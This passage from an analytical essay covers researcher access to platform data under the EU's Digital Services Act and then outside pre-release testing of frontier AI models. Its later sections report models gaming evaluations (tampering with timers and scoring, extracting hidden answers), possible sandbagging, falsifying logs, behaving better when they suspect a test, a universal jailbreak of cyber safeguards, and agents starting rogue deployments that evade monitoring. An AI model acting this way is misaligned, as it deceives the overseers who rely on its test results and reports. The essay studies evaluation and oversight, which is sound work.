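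Extensions can support experiments as well as observation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built one that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democracy, and the extension moved them up or down. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants, this shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Another independent experiment on X found that the platform's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right (PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

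These results don't refute the Meta studies, which tested other platforms in another year. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted hostile posts, while Meta's chronological feed changed everything at once and showed people less incivility but more politics. The other X study suggests that an algorithm may have a lasting effect on what users do, so that turning it off later changes little. If so, the Meta experiment could not have detected the effect, because its participants had used the algorithm for years. Neither X study needed the company's cooperation, so other researchers can test such explanations without waiting for a platform to agree.

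Automated collection can gather more data than donation because it needs no volunteers. A program can copy millions of public posts, and test accounts can record what the algorithm recommends to an invented user. But automated collection carries the legal risks that led NTIA's commenters to ask for a safe harbour, and it rarely shows who saw a post. *How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 Elections*, another paper from the Meta project, notes that earlier researchers often had to estimate who saw posts from who followed or mentioned an account, because usually only platforms have the actual figures.

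But a small independent sample may be enough to check a company's figures. The Nielsen sample was far smaller than Facebook's dataset, yet it pointed to 7% when Facebook's data showed 10%.

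## The EU's legal right of access to platform data

King and Persily had wanted a law requiring platforms to share data with researchers, and in 2022 the European Union passed one, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under its Article 40, a national regulator can order a very large platform to give approved researchers data that the platform does not publish. Applications opened in October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in a talk that Bruns summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

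### Which platforms and which data

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search, as well as online shops and pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the law has no category for large AI services. The duties start four months after designation, so researchers should be able to request OpenAI's data on ChatGPT from about December 2026.

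Researchers who want public data, such as posts that anyone can see, apply to the platform under Article 40(12). For other data, they go through a regulator under Article 40(4), which is open only to "vetted researchers." Their project must help explain a "systemic risk" in the EU or show whether a platform's measures against one are working. These risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and harm to children or public health.

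The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act that fills in the DSA's rules, sets out the detailed procedure. It gives examples of data that researchers might request, including users' networks of contacts, the posts each user saw, results from tests of new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. The networks and the logs would have been very useful to the academics who worked with Meta to study the 2020 US election.

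### One request, from application to refusal

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, which a team at two Dutch universities submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal opened. The team wanted to study how TikTok may have helped some candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election through hidden influencer marketing and political live streams. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, and for non-public data such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

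Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The team applied to the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was only an opinion. The regulator in the platform's base country makes the decision. For TikTok and most other very large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009), an application that another country's regulator passes on counts as an application to the Irish one. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the procedure was Irish.

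Article 40 sets seven conditions. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán refused the request because it failed five of them.

| What researchers must show | What went wrong with the TikTok request |
|---|---|
| They belong to a research organisation | The documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| They are independent of commercial interests | The team did not explain this fully enough |
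| Who funds the project | No problem reported |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | The team did not prove this sufficiently |
| They need this data, for this period | The team did not justify the data and time frames enough |
| The project concerns systemic risks in the EU | No problem reported |
| They will publish the results free of charge | The team did not explain what it could publish without breaching data protection |

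Two of the applicants had taken part in a trial run of the procedure at the European Research Council, and their data-handling plans met the standards that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure too much like a grant application. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also think they applied too early, because the Irish regulator did not publish its guidance until the month it refused them.

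The regulator rejected the request before TikTok had to respond. Better documents could probably fix most of the five problems, but a team without a good legal department would find that hard, even if its research question were important.

### What happens if the regulator approves

When the regulator approves an application, it issues a "reasoned request," which is an order specifying what data the platform must provide, how, by what date and for how long. The regulator publishes a summary on the portal so that other researchers can see which requests have been approved.

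The platform can then ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. If the platform says it lacks the data, the regulator checks whether it has justified this claim and whether the problem is temporary. If the platform objects on security grounds, the regulator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned conditions of access already prevent it. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

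A platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision can propose mediation. The platform pays the full cost, and the regulator may decline to take part. If mediation fails, the decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any time.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
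| Decide on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Regulator and platform | 40 working days at most |
| Provide the data | Platform | The date in the reasoned request |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the steps before delivery take 145 working days plus 30 days, or about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays or extensions. A platform can delay a request by several months by objecting, though an objection alone can't defeat it. The delay matters most for research on an election or a sudden crisis, where the results may arrive too late to be useful.

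The regulator also decides how researchers receive the data. The platform may send it to them, or they may have to analyse it in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system from which they cannot freely copy the data. The platform or an outside firm can run this system, and must keep records of who uses it. The operator must also give researchers enough computing power for their project, because a company could otherwise limit a study by providing a slow machine.

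Platforms must supply the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain what each variable means. They may not add their own restrictions on software or storage. But the regulator continues monitoring after the data is delivered and can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, as the law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

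### Finding out what data exist

Like the academics in Meta's election project, applicants have to know what to ask for. To help them, the delegated act requires each platform to publish a data catalogue. The catalogue must describe the data researchers can request and how the platform has organised it, and suggest a suitable form of access for each kind of data.

Each platform writes its own catalogue and doesn't have to list everything. The catalogue should especially cover data about the risks the platform identified in its yearly risk assessment. If the platform overlooked a risk or preferred not to mention it, the relevant data may well be missing from the catalogue. Platforms may also consider that a very detailed description could help attackers or expose personal data.

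Researchers can request data that are not in the catalogue, and regulators do not have to accept the form of access a platform suggests. But researchers who do not know that a table exists will struggle to request it, and even more to show that their project needs it. According to Bruns, Weller called the first catalogues "highly superficial." She advised researchers to think about what a platform must record to run its service, such as profiles of individual users and flags on suspicious posts. She also pointed them to work by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data platforms hold internally. GESIS was preparing a public monitor of the catalogues.

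What counts as data is also open to dispute, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, as Annabell points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). Annabell argues that platforms use this gap to offer ready-made sets of anonymous totals, which are of little use to researchers who want to read internal guidelines or study how moderators reach decisions. The delegated act's examples support a broader reading, since they include individual users' histories and information about moderation processes. Regulators have not yet settled the question in an order.

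### The first year of applications

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* reports that 116 researchers took part in a survey about the new right in the second quarter of 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Common subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access but national regulators were getting closer to granting it, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

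Four months later, Weller said that regulators had approved none. By then, the usual 80 working days had passed even for applications submitted on the day of the May count. So unless the applicants gave up, regulators must have refused the applications, sent them back for more work or extended the deadline. Weller said that regulators often question researchers over several rounds before considering approval.

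Part of the delay arises because so many platforms are based in Ireland, where one regulator has to handle most requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that researchers share some of the blame, because every incomplete application adds to the same queue. The regulator may also be right to start carefully, since later applicants would have an even harder time if a court overturned the first order because the regulator had missed a step. But nobody will know how well the rules on trade secrets, mediation and delivery work in practice until a platform has received and answered an order.

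### Public data

The route for public data is older and simpler, and many more people can use it. Applicants must meet only four of the seven conditions, those on commercial independence, funding, security and the need for the data. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, so non-profit groups can also apply (*Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM). Platforms must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

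The platform, not a regulator, decides whether a researcher qualifies, and the results vary widely. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to Snurblog, Bruns's website. Any difference in the quality of the applications they receive seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some platforms also ask for much more on their application forms than the law requires.

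A high approval rate does not guarantee good data either. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research tool as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy," and they turned to the slower procedure partly to get public posts that the tool did not return. Applicants for that procedure are supposed to consider first whether public data would be enough, so they may have to prove that a platform's public data are poor before a regulator will let them ask for anything better.

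The problems with public data started early. By April 2024 the Commission had asked 17 platforms and search engines to explain how they were complying (Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger, 2024).

### Fines and court cases

National regulators decide on vetted researchers' applications, but the Commission enforces the rules on very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress did in a case that partly concerned researchers' access to public data.

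In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One reason was that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data automatically, even when the law entitled them to the data. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, a few days before the application portal opened. It said that both companies made applying for public data so burdensome that researchers often ended up with incomplete or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission's May 2026 list of results on researcher access included AliExpress and X but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

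All of these cases concern public data. No orders for non-public data are in place yet, so the Commission has had none to enforce.

Researchers have also tried suing. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about Germany's federal election, though X contested the order. As of October 2026, according to Peers, EU case law had not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA this way. If they can, researchers would not have to wait for the Commission, whose cases take years.

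Some companies have gone to court to challenge their designation as very large platforms. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost in the General Court and have appealed, and Pornhub's challenge is still pending. A company that won would no longer have to give researchers access under Article 40.

### Yearly audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the DSA also requires every very large platform to pay an independent auditor to check each year whether it is meeting its duties, including its duty to give researchers access. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. This is much more access than vetted researchers get, or than auditors get under New York's hiring law.

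The platform chooses its own auditor. To limit the pressure this puts on auditors, the DSA bars them from selling the company certain other services for a year before and after the audit, from working for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. An auditor who could not examine something has to say so in the report and explain why. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulator and the Commission receive the full text, so the public is less likely than the authorities to learn what evidence was missing.

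Paid auditors sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. In 2026 Pornhub again refused to require age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). This suggests some independence of judgement, but anyone who visits the site can see how it checks ages, so the case shows little about how auditors deal with evidence that only the company holds.

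The platforms' own risk reports, published alongside the audits, hint at what such evidence might be. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as made with AI in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this covers all such videos on the platform. If there were 80 million, TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them, and if there were 300 million, about a quarter. An auditor with access to TikTok's systems could estimate the total from a random sample of videos. A vetted researcher could request the data for a similar test and, unlike the auditor, would not be paid by TikTok.

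### Objections from platforms and researchers

Platforms have objected that their data are too sensitive to share and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that platforms regularly sell data themselves. That is a fair point about their motives, but it doesn't remove the risk to users, who never agreed to take part in a study. The stronger reply is that applicants must show how they will protect the data, and that a regulator can keep the most sensitive data inside a secure environment.

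The law also weakens Facebook's earlier argument that European privacy law prevented it from sharing data. Under the delegated act, an order for access creates a legal obligation, which gives the platform a lawful basis for processing the personal data it must share.

Researchers worry more about the burden on themselves. Comparing three platforms takes three applications, and a team from several universities may need contracts between the universities to settle who is liable for a leak. These demands favour large, rich institutions. Goanta and Iamnitchi found the demands burdensome, but wrote that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. Shared legal advice and standard contracts would reduce the burden without weakening the safeguards, and GESIS has begun to advise applicants.

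CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Argentina, objects in *Data Access for Researchers* that limiting access to research on systemic risks narrows what researchers can study and may encourage them to stretch the idea of risk to fit their projects. In practice the list of risks is broad enough for most research on social media. The restriction to risks in the EU is more serious. Researchers from other continents may apply, but only to study those risks, so the law would not help anyone who wanted to repeat Meta's 2020 experiments on American voters.

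Applicants for non-public data must belong to an organisation whose main purpose is research or education, which largely excludes journalists. This is a loss, because journalists have uncovered many of the problems that researchers later studied. Defenders of the rule usually argue that universities have ethics boards and security staff, and that outsiders can still use public data if they meet the conditions, but problems with public access weaken this defence.

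### Who checks the extracted data

Compared with Meta's voluntary projects, Article 40 gives the platform much less control over what researchers may ask and how long they keep access. A regulator decides whether the researchers qualify, whether to accept the platform's objections and when access ends. The delegated act gives platforms no right to approve the results, although a regulator may include a confidentiality agreement in the access terms.

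The platform still describes its data and, once it receives an order, its staff write the code that extracts them. A legal duty to share data does not prevent mistakes in that code, and a mistake would be as hard to detect as the one in Facebook's dataset of shared links. The platform has to tell the regulator within three working days that it has provided access, but nobody has to check beforehand that the data are complete.

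Researchers can make some errors easier to spot by requesting a percentage of accounts instead of a fixed number. Suppose a platform has 80 million users in the EU, and its code wrongly drops half of them. If researchers request a random sample of 800,000 accounts, the platform can draw all 800,000 from the remaining half, and the file will look fine. If they request a random 1% of accounts, they will get about 400,000 instead of the expected 800,000. They can calculate the expected number because the DSA requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months. The comparison is rough, since the published number may include people without accounts, and both figures come from the same company. It would also miss a fault that left out certain posts but no users.

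For that kind of fault, researchers need a source outside the company, such as data donated by users or collected automatically. Weller also advised combining the new right with these methods. An independent sample can show that something is wrong, but usually not what caused it.

The Commission, the national regulator and the platform's yearly auditor could find out why records are missing from a researcher's dataset, because the DSA lets all three examine the platform's internal data to check compliance. An auditor could, for instance, rerun the extraction code and compare the result with the full database. None of them has to do this for any particular dataset, so a researcher who suspects that records are missing would first have to persuade one of them to investigate.

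## Testing frontier models before release

Evaluators who want to test a frontier model before release have usually been able to ask only its developer for access, whereas researchers who want a platform's data can ask an EU regulator to order the platform to share it. OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed pre-release tests since 2023. Evaluators now get much more access than they did then, but the developer still sets the terms.

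### How access has changed since 2023

METR says its first tests with developers were in March 2023, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It takes no payment for these tests, but companies let it use their models for free. In 2024 METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public models, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. In February 2025 OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-4.5 a week before release, and only to an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training).

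The US government's testing center announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST said developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. NIST's announcement included no results.

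Google's record with outside evaluators is harder to follow. METR evaluated a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), but its list of published evaluations includes none done in partnership with Google.

Companies can also withdraw access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and it resumed most testing around the end of September. AISI's *Building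 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made. The pause may have influenced the companies, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, since METR published a partnership evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

### What OpenAI gave METR

Four of METR's tests show how the terms changed in little more than a year. The details come from OpenAI's summaries of the o3 and GPT-5 tests and METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

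| | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Not stated |
| Version | Earlier checkpoints | Early checkpoints | Two checkpoints, the second of which became the final one | Final checkpoint, and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards |
| Chain of thought | No | In some tests | In some tests | Yes |
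| Background information | Some of OpenAI's internal test results | Answers to all of METR's key questions | Answers to a checklist | Updated answers to a questionnaire, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software |

The time METR had did not grow steadily, but it saw more of the model and learned more about how OpenAI had trained it.

METR could judge o3 only by the model's behavior, which was enough to catch it cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to make a computation faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer so that its program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR saw no sign of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide its abilities, but the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it.

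METR could look for sandbagging in GPT-5's chain of thought. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it, but such a monitor can miss cases. A similar monitor that METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 79% of the artificial examples in an earlier trial.

A clean chain of thought is also weak evidence if the developer has trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's results. METR said these answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for them. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not independently verified such statements and assumed they were true.

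Other evaluators of GPT-5 received a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The ordinary version refused every prompt in the longer tests run by SecureBio, which studies biological risks, so SecureBio could learn almost nothing about the model's abilities from those results. The helpful-only version answered, and performed about as well as the helpful-only version of o3. SecureBio could therefore conclude that the ordinary version's refusals, not a lack of knowledge, kept it from helping malicious users.

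The difference was even larger in one of Apollo Research's tests, which pressed the model to falsify a log. The ordinary GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. But OpenAI trains helpful-only versions differently, so this result doesn't prove that the public model has the same underlying tendency.

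### Why GPT-5.6 Sol gave no robust measurement

METR's main measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

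| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is longer than a day. If the evaluator leaves those attempts out, the rate is 50% and the time horizon is about a day. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model succeeds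 more than half the time even on the longest tasks, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and small changes in the data can move the result by hundreds of hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had risen much less when it counted cheating as success, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Deeper access could not solve this problem. The chain of thought may help an evaluator recognise cheating, but it doesn't reveal whether the model would have solved the task honestly. To find that out, METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or time to repeat its tests with different instructions, since it believes the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. Other evaluators have the same difficulty. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five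 frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

### A safeguard test that ended too early

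The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, including its safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's choice of requests hardly weakens such an unfavourable result, but if the safeguards had held, the institute would not have known whether other requests would get through.

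OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The institute could not check whether the final version worked, because of what The Decoder describes as a configuration issue in the deployed version. OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. One successful attack is enough to prove that safeguards can fail, as the institute had done, but showing that a repaired version rarely fails takes far more tests.

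### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses. The chance that an evaluator sees no failures in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may also be zero, but the test can't show that. An evaluator who wanted to rule out more than one failure in a million uses would need about three million clean runs.

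OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in 0.251% of coding tasks taken from its employees' real work, or about 1 in 400. An evaluator who ran 1,000 similar tasks would have an 8% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

Actual tests are often much smaller. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three scenarios that gave it a reason to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and it never did. Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and ten runs of a single scenario rule out only rates above about 26%. Repeating a scenario also provides little evidence about how the model would behave in situations the evaluator did not think of.

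The same uncertainty affects tests of ability. The UK institute gave GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos three times, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be from 3% to 56%, and Mythos's from 7% to 65%. Both models can complete the attack, but these results don't establish which is better at it.

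Short testing periods make these numbers hard to improve. If each run takes four hours and the evaluator can do ten at once, 1,000 runs take 400 hours, or almost 17 days, which is longer than the 15 days METR had with o3. The evaluator may also have to start again if the developer changes the model. On November 11, 2025, OpenAI told METR which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later.

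### When a model recognises the test

More runs help only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it believes a situation is real, but never when it believes that someone is testing it. If it recognises 90% of tests, the evaluator will measure

10% × 2% = 0.2%

which is a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises every test, the evaluator could do a million runs without a single failure. The rule of three would then suggest at most three failures in a million uses, when the real number was 20,000. As with logs from the wrong products, more data would not correct the error.

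There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. METR's staff read GPT-5's chain of thought and found that it sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in, and once named the exact METR task it was working on. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it acted deceptively. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the model behaved better when it suspected a test.

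GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without mentioning them. Evaluators can't tell which from the chain of thought, because it would contain nothing about a test in either case.

More realistic tests are probably the best remedy. OpenAI has the new model respond to real conversations that users had with an earlier model. These should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, but outside evaluators seldom have such conversations because privacy concerns make usage logs hard to obtain.

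### The passage OpenAI had removed

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because people can train such a model further, OpenAI first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested it. OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated the experiments.

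OpenAI let reviewers suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, but only those it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as fully implemented, including five of the six it considered most urgent.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need OpenAI's stricter safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not tell METR what they were.

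In discussing the recommendation on which it was least satisfied, METR had referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the removal in a footnote. It said it had not changed its conclusions, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked it to. But readers can't find out how the draft differed or whether the difference mattered.

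OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which require them to get its written approval before publishing. Its confidential information includes unreleased models, their checkpoints (saved versions), anything they produce, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator can therefore be freer to publish results from the public model than from an earlier checkpoint or a version without safeguards, so deeper access can give OpenAI more control over the findings.

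METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its reports only for confidential material. It said the reviews of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol led to no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Pymetrics, by contrast, could not stop its auditors from publishing. METR supports such trials of outside evaluation, but warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol test as "robust formal oversight."

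### Who decides when to test, and what follows

OpenAI says outside tests protect it against blind spots and against confirming what it already believes. It offers to pay all its evaluators, whatever they find, though some decline. By default, evaluators get a model that is ready for public release, or intended to be. OpenAI provides more sensitive access, such as to helpful-only models, when an evaluation requires it and the evaluator can meet strict security conditions.

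The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier model developers, takes a similar position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside evaluators: checking the developer's own tests, testing its claims by different methods, and adding expertise the developer lacks. The forum recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It adds that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely, and that outside tests complement a company's internal safety process but don't replace it.

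The forum wants developers to bring in evaluators at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. For open-ended tests, it prefers models that are close to release or already public, because results from an unfinished version may not apply to the product. This timing makes sense for the risk of misuse by customers, but a company may use a model internally for some time before release, and thieves could steal its weights during that period. METR noted that by the time it received access to GPT-5, the best time to act on any serious risks of this kind had already passed. It responded by judging whether somewhat more capable successors would also be safe, but such a forecast depends on progress staying close to the trend.

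Critics object that the developer also decides what to do with the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that evaluations are of limited use when evaluators can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company can ignore them. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked, though he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

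Outside evaluations have led to improvements. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute broke them, and it changed its gpt-oss experiments after the outside reviews. But OpenAI chose how to respond in both cases, and the UK institute could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic did not submit it.

Testing a finished model may not be enough to answer some questions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would have to find out whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment test can't determine this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

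## Two investigations in 2026 on terms the companies set

METR came closer to that kind of internal access twice in 2026. From February to March, it assessed how four developers used AI agents internally, and in the summer, two of its staff helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The companies shared much more than they had for earlier outside evaluations, but they could keep some of it out of the public reports.

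### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR assessed companies instead of single models, and designed the process to repeat periodically, whether or not a release was due. This avoids the late access METR had with GPT-5.

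METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become more robust within months.

The public report took three steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
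3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits in response to comments.

No company could veto the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required a company's approval. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that the report omitted some interesting details supporting its main claims without noting their removal.

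In its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that the companies "had no editorial control." That is true of METR's wording and conclusions, but a company that decides which facts may appear can still weaken the public case for a conclusion.

### The right to leave silently

A company could also leave the pilot at any point before it approved the release of its information, even after reading METR's private report. The public could not tell a company that had left from one that had never taken part.

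Suppose METR measures how often the monitoring systems at five companies catch a misbehaving agent, and the rates are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30%, an average of 72%. If the fifth company withdraws after reading its private report, the average rises to 82.5%, and readers don't know that a company is missing.

This bias would normally make the industry look safer, because a company with a good result has little reason to leave. METR's warning about small rogue deployments therefore doesn't depend on whether a fifth company left. Its more reassuring finding, that agents could not make such deployments highly robust, is less reliable for companies outside the report.

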